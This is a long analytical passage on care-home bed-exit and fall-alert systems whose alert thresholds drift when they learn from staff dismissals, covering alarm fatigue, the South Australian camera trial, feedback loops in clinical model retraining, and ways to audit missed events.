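Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, had found much the same in 13,179 homes between 2011 and 2017. Homes reported 60% of 98,669 hospital stays for major injuries from falls. Those that reported less than half had slightly better official quality ratings than those that reported at least 80%. The homes that reported less than half also had twice the share of Black residents (16.3% against 8.0%) and somewhat fewer hours of care from registered nurses.

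These assessments go to the government, and a home may well have described the fall in its own notes. Whether such under-reporting would mislead an alert system therefore depends on which record the system uses.

Staff have understandable reasons to leave falls out of incident reports. Haines, Cornwell and colleagues (2008), in *Documentation of in-hospital falls on incident reports*, mention time pressure and the perception of blame. *Staffing and patient-related factors affecting inpatient falls in a psychiatric hospital* adds that psychiatric patients may be less able to give an accurate account of an unwitnessed fall. Even video doesn't settle every case. In *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia*, by Jones, Davis and colleagues (2025), trained reviewers watched clips of residents on the ground and recognised 41 of 50 falls. They had trouble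 with people who slid slowly from the bed to the floor, which is a weakness when video is used to check bed-exit alerts.

### Who loses protection first

If each person had a separate threshold, the most restless residents would lose the most protection, and the gap could be large. Two hypothetical residents each try to leave bed twice a month, and staff answer every true alert. One also makes 20 harmless movements a month and the other makes 400. With the same rule and the same 70% target, the calm resident's threshold stays at 1, and the sensor still detects 84% of attempts. The restless resident's threshold rises to 2.75, and the sensor detects 23%.

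Some difference between them is reasonable, since staff have to make far more visits to the restless resident. A designer who considered one missed attempt as bad as 50 false alerts would set that resident's threshold at about 1.7 and catch 62% of attempts. The dismissal rule goes much further, even though staff have not ignored a single true alert.

Staff probably do pay less attention to such a person. A nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study in intensive care, described a patient who had been there for several days with the same alarm sounding continuously. Without checking first, the nurse "would just press the button to silence it." A system that learned from those presses would send fewer alerts about a patient the nurse was already neglecting.

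Many alarms may also mean that a patient is already getting a lot of care. Bonafide and colleagues filmed one child in intensive care whose equipment gave 1,430 alarms in five hours, while the median filmed session had 75. A nurse was at the bedside for 1,378 of the child's alarms. Software that learned from the lack of any further response might learn to make this child's alarms quieter, which would be safe only while the nurse was in the room.

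Understaffed shifts create a similar problem. If the invented ward's day staff answer every true alert and its night staff dismiss half, separate thresholds would settle at 1.90 by day and 2.65 by night. Patients would then have the least sensitive sensor when the fewest staff are on duty. A single threshold would settle at 2.15 if both shifts had equal numbers of events. The sensor would then catch 44% of attempts at any hour, so understaffing at night would also reduce patients' protection during the day.

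How a system defines a dismissal can make this worse. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses in the larger Philadelphia video study took 5.5 minutes to respond when there had been no previous alarm and 10.7 minutes when there had. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours if the increases compound. A system that counted ten minutes without a response as a dismissal would tend to record a patient's first alarm as answered and later ones as dismissed. It would also record more dismissals late in a shift than early on.

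Understaffing may increase harm while reducing the evidence of it. AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary of the inspector general's findings, notes higher rates of serious falls in homes with fewer nurses. If those nurses also have less time to write reports, the system would get the least correction in the homes where serious falls are most common. Night shifts may be an exception. In Toyabe's hospital, only 6 of 50 night-time falls lacked an incident report, compared with 22 of 69 during the day. Nearly all falls of patients with cognitive disorders also had an incident report.

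A model can rank patients equally well in two groups even if doctors test one group less. Chang and colleagues prove this for groups with the same characteristics and the same risks. Under certain assumptions, it also holds when the less-tested group is at lower risk. Problems arise when doctors overlook cases in the higher-risk group, which in a care home could easily be the restless residents. The proofs also cover only ranking, and a model can rank residents perfectly while giving all of them scores too low to reach a fixed threshold.

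Updating a model can sharply reduce alerts for one group even as the overall figures improve. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to simulate an update to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. The update added laboratory results, which were still missing for about 17% of the 78,475 visits three hours after arrival. They compared the updated model with one retrained on the old data, and each model flagged the 20% of visits it rated riskiest.

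| | Retrained on old data | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients flagged, overall | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Flagged patients who were admitted | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Admitted patients without results flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% |

At a second hospital, the share of untested admitted patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Most of the loss in the first hospital's admission model came from inferring that patients without test results are probably less ill, which is correct on average because doctors tend to test sicker patients. The updated model estimated untested patients' risk more accurately than before, but those who did need admission fell behind tested patients in the ranking. At the first hospital, patients covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, had the largest relative loss, from 6.3% to 0.7%.

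This model learned from what staff had not done, though not from dismissals. A missing blood test lowered a patient's place on the list, much as an unanswered alert might lower a resident's. The update was simulated and affected nobody's care.

A limit on alerts can also stop alerts for whole types of event. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a simulated warning system for nine symptoms. With a separate alarm limit for each symptom, nausea alarms had a positive predictive value of 28.5% and caught about a third of cases in which nausea got worse. To reduce alarm fatigue, the researchers then capped alarms across all symptoms at 10% of treatments and tried a single risk threshold of 41% for all of them. Positive predictive value rose for seven of the nine symptoms, but nausea and anxiety, which got worse least often, no longer produced any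 alarms.

### When fewer alerts make people safer

The worked example assumes that staff behaviour stays the same when the threshold changes, which biases the comparison against quieter systems. If a higher threshold removes mostly false alerts, staff may begin to trust the remaining alerts and answer more of them.

Laboratory evidence supports this. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. For people who behave this way, a higher positive predictive value raises the response rate.

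How much a ward gains depends on how well staff can tell true alerts from false ones. The table shows how many of the invented ward's 20 real attempts staff would respond to each month. In the last row, staff can't tell which alerts are true, and the percentage they respond to equals the percentage that are true.

| Staff behaviour | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.90 | Threshold 2.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
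| Answer every true alert | 16.8 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Always answer half of true alerts | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Answer in proportion to the share that is true | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Staff who have no clues about which alerts are true reach nearly twice as many patients with the quieter system, but staff who already recognise true alerts reach fewer.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this difference in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When people had no way to check an alarm and half or fewer were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check alarms against other information, even if checking took more effort, though workload from other tasks did affect the result. A nurse who can glance at a video image or knows the patient well is closer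 to the people who could check, at least on a quiet shift, so removing alerts would help that nurse less.

A quieter system helps if the response rate rises by a larger factor than sensitivity falls. Raising the threshold from 1.00 to 1.90 cuts sensitivity from 84% to 54%, so staff who used to answer half of true alerts would have to answer at least 78% to reach as many patients as before. If they answered all of them, they would reach 10.8 patients a month instead of 8.4. At 2.65, better attention could not make up for the lost sensitivity, because even staff who answered every true alert would reach only 5.2.

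Staff may also not start responding quickly again until the sensor has lost much of its sensitivity. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. In the invented ward, only 27% of alerts are true at a threshold of 1.90, so staff might still be nearly as slow as before, even though much of the sensitivity is already gone. The ward would not reach 39% until the threshold was about 2.25, where the sensor catches only 40% of attempts. A better detector could reach 39% without that loss of sensitivity.

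The clinical evidence for recovery is mixed. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an American transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that changed its default alarm settings and trained its nurses. Recorded alarms fell about 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but as the title indicates, the changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports a small improvement among nurses, but the manual told them how to respond, so the improvement may have little to do with noise.

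*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports a more encouraging result. Nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits to the patient and switched off unnecessary measurements more often than a control group. Within the reminder group, repeated alarms also fell and response times shortened. These nurses chose which alarms to remove, whereas a dismissal rule would choose by score.

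Recovered attention is most likely to outweigh suppression when staff ignore alerts because they distrust them, when they have no quick way to check one, and when the threshold stops rising early. Suppression is more likely to outweigh recovered attention when staff ignore alerts because they are busy with other patients. Fewer false alerts would free some of their time, but if two people need help at once, one still has to wait. The system records the waiting person's alert as another false one and raises the threshold again.

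Trusting a quiet system carries its own risk. Manzey and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing when it doesn't. In the invented ward, silence is correct (nobody is leaving bed) 99.6% of the time at the start and 98.5% of the time at a threshold of 2.65. Hardly any nurse would notice that difference from experience, although it means the system misses almost five times as many attempts to leave bed. A nurse who trusts the system may also look into rooms less often between alerts, and those visits are one of the few ways to discover that someone got up without triggering an alert.

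## Has this kind of learning failure been observed?

No care alarm is known to have learned from dismissals and then suppressed true alerts. The closest field example is an Australian camera trial in which staff stopped answering every alert while engineers were still adjusting the software. Simulations show that hospital prediction models can get worse when developers retrain them on data that the models' own predictions have altered. Computer security teams already train filters on analysts' decisions about which alerts matter.

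### The South Australian camera trial

From March 2021 to March 2022, South Australia's health department, SA Health, tested cameras and microphones at two residential sites. According to the department, these were Northgate House, a specialist mental health service, and the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022) reports that the trial followed a 2015 scandal in which a hidden camera caught a carer abusing a nursing home resident.

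The software monitored video and audio for falls, screams and calls for help. When it detected one, it sent a text message to an off-site monitoring centre, and an operator there phoned the staff. Operators saw no footage. Recording in bedrooms required consent, which 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians gave.

The consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial, described the AI as "designed to learn over time", according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. Alalouff, writing for the trade publication IFSEC Insider, lists the changes made during the trial. The supplier acted out movements for the system to learn from and issued software patches, some to stop it from mistaking a coat on a chair for a person. The trial team also reduced the sensitivity of the audio devices because the homes were noisy. That may have made the system less likely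 to pick up a quiet call for help, though the published accounts give no separate results for sound.

SA Health and the two sites had expected up to 10 false alerts a day. They got about three times as many, or more than 12,000 over the year, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Many came from a "sit fall" alert added in October 2021. Care staff often drop to one knee beside a resident, and the software classified this as a fall.

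The Australian staff were overwhelmed, even though 12,000 alerts a year across 57 residents is about 0.6 per resident per day. The Basel radar rooms had about ten bed-exit alerts per patient per day. But alerts in Australia were more frequent than the average in the busiest periods, and each one meant a phone call that was nearly always pointless. Midway through the trial, staff became able to pause the alerts, and they did so 18 times, according to Crikey (2022). In the final months they could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall.

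PwC counted 12,000 alerts that were "not verified as 'true events'", and the health minister then described them as 12,000 occasions when no resident was at risk. But the total presumably also includes alerts that nobody answered, since those could hardly have been verified. Many of the 12,000 were triggered by crouching staff, so most were probably false, but a few may have been real events that nobody checked. Counting those as false alerts would be the same error a learning system makes when it treats a dismissal as a false alert.

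### What the detection figures mean

The system also missed most of the events it was supposed to detect. Alalouff reports that it caught less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021, and 22% between January and March 2022. Crikey reports that it detected real falls accurately, which is hard to reconcile with missing 78% of events even in the better period.

Neither Alalouff nor InnovationAus explains how PwC counted the actual events or how many there were. The count must have included events that the system missed, or the detection rate would have been 100%. The homes' own incident reports are a likely source. If so, the count would leave out falls that nobody wrote up, and the true detection rate could be lower than 22%. On the other hand, if the count included falls in bedrooms where residents had refused recording, the system could not have detected those falls. Chance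 could also explain much of the rise, since there were only a few events in three months.

The trial is good evidence of alarm fatigue, and it shows that a system can produce a large number of false alerts and still miss most real events. But it is poor evidence of learning from dismissals. None of the published accounts mentions using staff responses as training data. A system that was learning to stay quiet should have detected fewer events as staff stopped responding, but this one detected more and was still producing many false alerts at the end.

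The reduction in audio sensitivity doesn't count as threshold drift either, because people chose it openly for a stated reason.

PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia Oct 2022* (2022) interprets the trial more negatively, as a sign that video surveillance may disrupt care. Staff reported that answering false alerts took time away from residents and from giving out medicines. A federal spokeswoman quoted in SEN News' *Vivotek Rejects False Alarms Claims* said that the false alerts had not put anyone in danger. That may be true of each false alert on its own, but it leaves out their effect on the response to the real fall. The cameras stayed on the walls afterwards but were switched off, according to a ministerial reply in Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*.

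### Hospital models that change their own data

Most evidence about harmful retraining comes from simulations. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such feedback loops as "not yet observed in healthcare", although researchers had noted them in software that predicts where crime will occur.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctors believe it, they may switch from treatment to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the mistaken prediction looks correct in the data used to train the next version.

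The team used records of 31,269 intensive care stays at one American hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. They set the first model's false positive rate to 20%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. At each update, they took the survivors whom the model had wrongly flagged and changed their recorded outcome to death, with a probability that represented how much clinicians trusted the model. When clinicians trusted it completely, the false positive rate rose with every update.

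Without this feedback, the model updated yearly did much better than one that nobody had retrained since 1997, but with the feedback, the old model did better. The damage was greatest when each update used only the newest data, because those data included no records from before the model's introduction to offset the altered ones. Partial trust in the model slowed the decline. Trust that fell as the model got worse helped with one type of model but not with another.

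A simple statistical model's false positive rate rose while the usual measure of how well it ranked patients stayed stable. The scores had risen together, so patients kept roughly the same order, but more of the survivors were now above the threshold. A hospital that tracked only the ranking measure would have missed the increase in false positives.

This loop makes a model raise too many alerts, whereas a bed-exit system that learned from dismissals would raise too few. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) states that the results also hold in reverse, when missed cases are the errors that change the records. The experiments covered only false positives, so the claim about missed cases rests on the symmetry of the mathematics.

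The later paper uses p for the chance that a model's error becomes the recorded outcome. In the reverse case on a ward, p would be the chance that a real event without an alert goes unrecorded. For falls, p might be moderate, since a quarter of the falls Toyabe found in hospital notes had no incident report. For safe trips out of bed, it would be close to 1 because nobody normally records them.

Lowering p by correcting some errors at random protected the model more than a stricter alert threshold did. The team compared a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with half of those errors corrected at random, with a model that wrongly flagged 10% and had none corrected. About the same number of wrong labels entered the first update in both cases, but the first model degraded considerably less. The stricter threshold had removed only borderline errors, while the random corrections also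 removed some that the model had made with high confidence.

### Correct alerts that look wrong

Retraining can also make an accurate model less accurate. If a radar alert brings a nurse in time to prevent a fall, the data used to retrain the system will show an alert with no fall after it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. Once clinicians act on a risk score, the score affects what happens to patients, so a new version trained on those outcomes gives misleading estimates of risk.

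Vaid and colleagues put numbers on this kind of problem in a 2023 simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises two of the results:

- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.
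- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury.

When a hospital introduced two models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to I.M. Matters (2023). A care home with separate systems for fall risk and bed exits could have the same problem. If the first system leads staff to help a resident more often, the resident will seem safer in the second system's data than they would be without that help.

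*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) recounts a well-known case of a model learning a wrong lesson from real hospital records. The model classed pneumonia patients who also had asthma as low risk. The usual explanation is that doctors treated these patients more intensively, so more of them survived. Using the model to decide who needed care could have been dangerous. However, it learned this before its own predictions could affect anyone, so the error did not come from a feedback loop. The paper argues that systems that keep learning after installation could pick up similar errors later, when nobody is examining them as closely. It also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

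These studies cover parts of the problem but leave out the step that matters most for a bed alarm.

| What happened | What the record shows | Evidence on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The system missed a real event, and nobody recorded it | No event | The reverse of the error that Adam and colleagues simulated |
| A true alert brought help, and the harm never happened | An alert with no harm after it | The problem Liley and colleagues describe |
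| Staff dismissed a true alert | A false alert | Neither of these studies covers it |

In the last row, the system was right and a person supplied the wrong label. Adam and colleagues did not measure this case, because they define error amplification as a process that begins with the model's own mistakes. On a ward, dismissals could start error amplification by raising the alert threshold until the system missed more real events.

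There is evidence of at least one such feedback loop in real data outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of house price estimates on the American property website Zillow, which found that the model amplified its own errors, particularly when it had overestimated prices. Zillow's estimates can later be compared with sale prices, but there is no equivalent check for an exit that a bed alarm missed.

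### Filters for computer security alerts

Computer security is the closest working parallel, because its filters often learn from the people who handle the alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications about the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. In one large organisation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Analysts cope by skimming alerts or by writing rules that suppress whole groups of them, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

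A common type of filter trains on analysts' past decisions about which alerts were worth investigating. It then removes alerts similar to those they dismissed, before anyone sees them. In the survey's model of the workflow, analysts' feedback shapes both later filtering and the detectors' settings. The invented ward has the same loop, but security teams describe theirs as normal practice.

The survey's definitions make finer distinctions than an ordinary bed-alarm log does. They separate whether an alert was really malicious, how the analyst labelled it and what the filter did with it. They also put alerts that nobody made a decision on in their own category. A care system that made the same distinctions would not treat an unanswered alert as a false one.

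Some filters have performed well. In a 2021 study at a single organisation, a screening system caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts. DeepCASE, which has analysts label groups of similar events instead of single alerts, cut their workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. A 2023 system halved the number of false positives, but Ndichu and colleagues note that its developers did not follow its performance over time. Ban, who co-wrote the survey, led both the 2021 and the 2023 studies. These results show that software can, at first, remove many useless alerts while missing few important ones. Because they are snapshots, they cannot show whether a filter stays safe after years of learning from the alerts it let through.

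Security designers also set an explicit limit on the harm. The survey reports that working systems are typically allowed to suppress less than 2% of real threats. On the invented ward, a 2% limit on lost true alerts would let the threshold rise only from 1.00 to about 1.07. That would remove about 16 of the 159 false alerts a month, whereas the dismissal rule removed at least 130. But designers can enforce such a limit only if they find out which suppressed alerts were true.

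Security teams' filters work on alerts that a detector has already produced, so a team that keeps the suppressed alerts can examine them later. A bed sensor with a raised threshold may produce nothing to keep. Attackers also try to make their actions look harmless, which patients getting out of bed do not do, so failure rates from one field would not carry over to the other.

### Why a case in care would be hard to find

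The South Australian trial became public because it was noisy. Staff complained, the government had commissioned an independent evaluation, and a new minister had political reasons to criticise a project his predecessors had started. A system that gradually went quiet would draw few complaints, and staff might well welcome the change.

Incident records depend on somebody noticing the failure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1109* (2025) covers the South Australian trial, but the entry dates from June 2025, almost three years after newspapers reported it. An automatic classifier filed it under "lack of capability or robustness". A fall that a bed alarm missed after months of bad training could easily end up in the same category, because whoever reported it would know only that no alert had sounded.

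Investigators of a single fall would struggle to show that training had caused a missed alert. In the Hart case on Chelmer ward, the log at least showed that an alert had sounded and that somebody had reset it, but a suppressed alert might leave no entry. One missed exit also wouldn't prove that anything had changed, because the invented ward's sensor missed about three attempts a month even at its original setting. Investigators would need a recording of the event and a copy of the earlier software to check whether the old version would have raised an alert.

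Even a large archive of recordings may not include the falls that a system missed. The South Australian system saved the 90 seconds before each detected event and the five minutes after it, and kept the clips for seven years. Alalouff calls this an audit trail for all alerts received. The clips would be excellent for checking false alerts but of little use for finding missed falls.

Testing before installation would not reveal the problem either. Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions that clinicians do not see. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial cannot capture error amplification, because unseen predictions cannot affect what clinicians do. The same applies to dismissals, since staff cannot dismiss alerts they never receive.

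The same problem can arise in medicine without any software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how research on diagnosed patients shapes what doctors look for, so doctors can keep overlooking a group whose illness often goes undiagnosed. Like a bed alarm's developers, these doctors would have little reason to suspect that cases were missing.

The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that learning from dismissals is safe, and also weak evidence of hidden harm, because few care products are known to learn this way and there may have been few chances for one to fail. The nearest live test, the New York trial of vaccine reminders, lasted only six weeks. Its software aimed to suppress a fixed share of reminders, so the total could have stayed steady even if the software had begun suppressing them for different patients.

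## How can threshold drift be audited?

Threshold drift is a gradual change in what it takes to raise an alert, made without a deliberate, reviewed decision. Events missed because of this drift produce no alert, so an auditor needs a record of what the system filtered out and a way to find out what actually happened.

### Why the usual figures do not reveal misses

Alert counts, dismissal rates and positive predictive value describe only the alerts the system sent. If a ward gets 600 alerts and 60 are true, the positive predictive value is 10% whether the system missed 5 real events or 144.

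Positive predictive value can fall while sensitivity rises. After its software update, the camera system in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* caught a larger share of falls, but the published rates imply that its positive predictive value fell from about 52% to 42%. The residents were different in the two periods, so the update may not explain the change. Anyone looking only at the alerts would have thought the system had got worse, but the researchers could measure its sensitivity because two reviewers had watched all the usable video. The staff's own fall reports had a positive predictive value of 100% but missed most of the falls.

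Successful alerts can also look false in an audit, as they can in retraining data. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If extra appointments keep flagged patients from returning, the model's correct predictions count as errors.

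A drop in alerts is just as ambiguous, because it could result from a better detector, calmer residents, a higher threshold or an unplugged sensor.

### What the log has to contain

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical AI model. Its nine fields include the model version, the inputs, the output, the patient's outcome and any feedback from staff. An audit of bed-exit alerts needs much the same information, plus the threshold and its history.

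| What to record | Invented entry | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, including those below the threshold | 02:14:05, bed 12, score 1.8, no alert | How many events the system suppressed, and how narrowly |
| Threshold and model version in force | 2.65, version 4.1 | Whether an earlier version would have raised an alert |
| Every change to a setting | 2.60 to 2.65, automatic, 74% of alerts dismissed, no approval | Who or what moved the threshold, and why |
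| Every staff response | Alert 04:02:10, reset from the office 04:02:45, nobody entered the room | Whether anyone checked on the person |
| Periods without monitoring | Sensor offline 03:10 to 03:40 | Whether silence means that nothing happened |
| What staff found later | Bed 12, on the floor at 02:31 | Whether the system missed a real event |

The scores below the threshold matter most in an audit, as a trial of MedLog in Bern shows. An intensive care unit there used MedLog for 114 days to keep records of a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. The 223,840 records, from 212 patients, showed that the model's score tended to fall as a patient's last laboratory test got older. Even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could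 easily have taken the low score as reassuring, and a log of alerts alone would have contained no evidence of the problem.

The hospital also used the same log to suppress alerts openly. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many alarms in that hour as those who stayed stable, so the team stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors. This suppression was not threshold drift, because people examined the evidence and made a decision they can revisit.

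A log that links responses to outcomes can also correct misleading dismissals. In a MedLog trial in Vietnam, the team reviewed alerts for one patient whose tetanus became severe. Clinicians had confirmed eight alerts at the time. They had dismissed another five or marked them as uncertain, but those five came within six hours before the patient reached the most severe grade.

Noori and colleagues suggest detailed recording during trials and after major updates, with sampling at other times to save storage. That is sensible for a bed sensor's video and raw signals. Scores and settings take up little space, and the invented ward from earlier sections would produce only about 1,000 scores a month, so there is little reason to discard them. They need to be kept for years, because that ward's threshold took 33 months to rise from 1.00 to 2.65. Some intensive care monitors overwrite their logs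 after 90 days, which is too soon to capture the whole of such a rise.

Even a complete log leaves out movements the sensor never registered. One fall in the camera study happened outside the camera's field of view.

### Replaying a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of recorded events whose labels people have checked independently of the alerts. An auditor runs every version of the software on the same recordings, using the threshold that applied to each resident, and compares which real events raise an alert.

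Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* to compare several intensive care systems. They replayed hospital records hour by hour, showing each system only what was available at that time, and checked its alerts against 442 known events. For deterioration measured by several signs together, a simple threshold rule detected 84.6% of events and sent 45.3 alerts for each one it detected. Adding a 12-hour pause after each alert reduced this to 5.9 alerts per detected event, but detection also fell to 69.7%, a loss that the alert count alone would not have shown.

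Suppose a care home has recordings of 100 real bed exits. The original version of the monitoring system detects 84 of them, and the current version detects 70. Both versions were tested on the same recordings, so the difference cannot come from a quieter month or different residents. The auditor can also review each exit that only the original detected. Either version's performance on future exits is less certain, since detecting 84 of 100 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 75% to 91%.

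Most of the work is in building the set. The reviewers in the camera study had 6,272 hours of usable video containing 74 falls, or about 85 hours per fall. Bed exits are much more common, so a set of them would take less work to build. Once a set is built, each replay takes little effort, provided the maker keeps old versions working.

The recordings must come from continuous monitoring or random periods, because clips saved only when an alert sounded, like those in the South Australian trial, leave out nearly all of the system's misses. A set of recordings also becomes less useful as residents and equipment change. If the maker trains the software on the set, the results will look too good.

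### Running the original version silently

An auditor can also run the original version alongside the current one on live data, without showing the original's alerts to staff. This adapts the silent trials that hospitals run before launching a new model. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting a kidney blockage in infants scored 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The team traced the problem to differences in the patients and the image format, and corrected versions scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

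An audit of drift runs the older version silently alongside the current one, whereas silent tests usually run the newer version. In the invented ward, the current version, with a threshold of 2.65, sends about 9 alerts a month, while the original would have sent about 175. Reviewing the 166 extra alerts would uncover about 12 of the 15 real attempts that the current version misses, or about one for every 14 reviews. Reviewing a random sample of all suppressed movements would uncover about one for every 68.

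Running a second copy requires extra computing power and the maker's cooperation. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent copy detects someone who may be in danger. Withholding every such alert to keep the comparison clean would be hard to justify if a person might be lying on the floor.

This comparison cannot reveal events that both versions miss, about three a month in the invented ward. There is also little guidance on how to run it well. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and which measures they use.

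### Staging test events

In a staged test, a staff member gets out of an unused bed and checks whether the alert reaches the right phone. The test takes a few minutes and is a good way to find faults in the sensor, network or phone, but it measures sensitivity poorly.

Acted-out events are usually easier to detect than residents' real ones. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* describes systems that were 95% to 100% accurate when healthy volunteers pretended to fall. Systems tested on people with dementia did less well. One reason, according to *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms*, is that people who really fall try to protect themselves, whereas volunteers follow instructions.

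Audit results also depend on which types of fall are staged. The system in *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* detected every staged forward fall, 87.5% of backward falls and 75% of slow collapses. In the camera study of people with parkinsonian disorders, 73% of real falls were backward and fewer than 10% were forward. A home that staged only forward falls would test an easy case that was uncommon among those residents.

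Drift can make staged tests even more misleading. Suppose that in the invented ward, a healthy nurse's exits from bed score 4 on average and patients' exits score 2, with the same spread. At a threshold of 2.65, the sensor would detect 91% of the nurse's exits but only 26% of the patients'. If it passed 20 out of 20 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 17%, even for the staged movement. Staff should mark the tests in the log so that a learning system does not train on them.

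### Reviewing a sample of suppressed events

The most direct way to estimate misses is to check a random sample of the movements that the software scored but did not report. The reviewer needs video or some other independent evidence, and should not know the score.

Suppose a system suppressed 10,000 events, and a reviewer checks 500 of them and finds that 2 were real. That is 0.4%, for an estimate of 40 real events among the 10,000. But this estimate is based on only 2 events, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.44% under the exact binomial method, which the camera study also used. If the system's alerts caught 60 real events in the same period, its sensitivity is 60 divided by the sum of 60 and the number of real events it missed.

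| | Real events missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for misses | 5 | 92% |
| Best estimate | 40 | 60% |
| Upper limit for misses | 144 | 29% |

At two minutes per event, this review would take about 17 hours and still not show whether the system was good or dreadful.

The reviewer can find more real events with the same 500 checks by selecting more of the events near the threshold, where real ones are more likely. Real events that had a lower chance of selection then count for more.

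| Suppressed events | Total | Reviewed | Real | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the threshold | 500 | 100 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| All others | 9,500 | 400 | 0 | 23.75 | 0 |

The estimate is still 40 misses, but the approximate 95% range is now 18 to 134. This puts sensitivity between 31% and 77%, a range of 46 percentage points, down from 63. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring events, because finding no misses in 400 checks is consistent with up to 87 among the 9,500. If another 400 checks of that group also found none, the upper limit for total misses would drop to about 97.

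Spending nearly all the checks near the threshold would be a mistake. If the reviewer had checked only 100 of the 9,500 low-scoring events and found nothing, that group could still contain up to 344 real ones. This matters especially for a system that may have learned from bad labels, because it could give very low scores to a whole type of real exit.

A bad scoring model can make the weighted estimate less precise but does not bias it, because a person still decides which sampled cases are real, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. The benefit of a good scoring model varies widely. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided cases into groups, then sampled more heavily the cases in each group that looked most likely to be errors. On images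 of handwritten digits, this reduced the typical squared error to about a ninth of that from plain random sampling. On credit data, it was about 1.4 times as efficient as random sampling. On one set of breast cancer data, favouring suspicious cases without grouping them first did slightly worse than random sampling.

Reviewers also miss real events. In the earlier study of video from assisted living, they recognised 41 of 50 falls. If reviewers here missed events at the same rate, the estimate of 40 would rise to about 49.

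### Matching alerts to falls and deteriorations

Staff learn of some events without the alert system. An auditor can list falls, injuries and emergency transfers from notes and hospital records, then look up what the system did just before each one. This check takes little work and focuses on the events that matter most. It is also the easiest one to start with because it needs no video.

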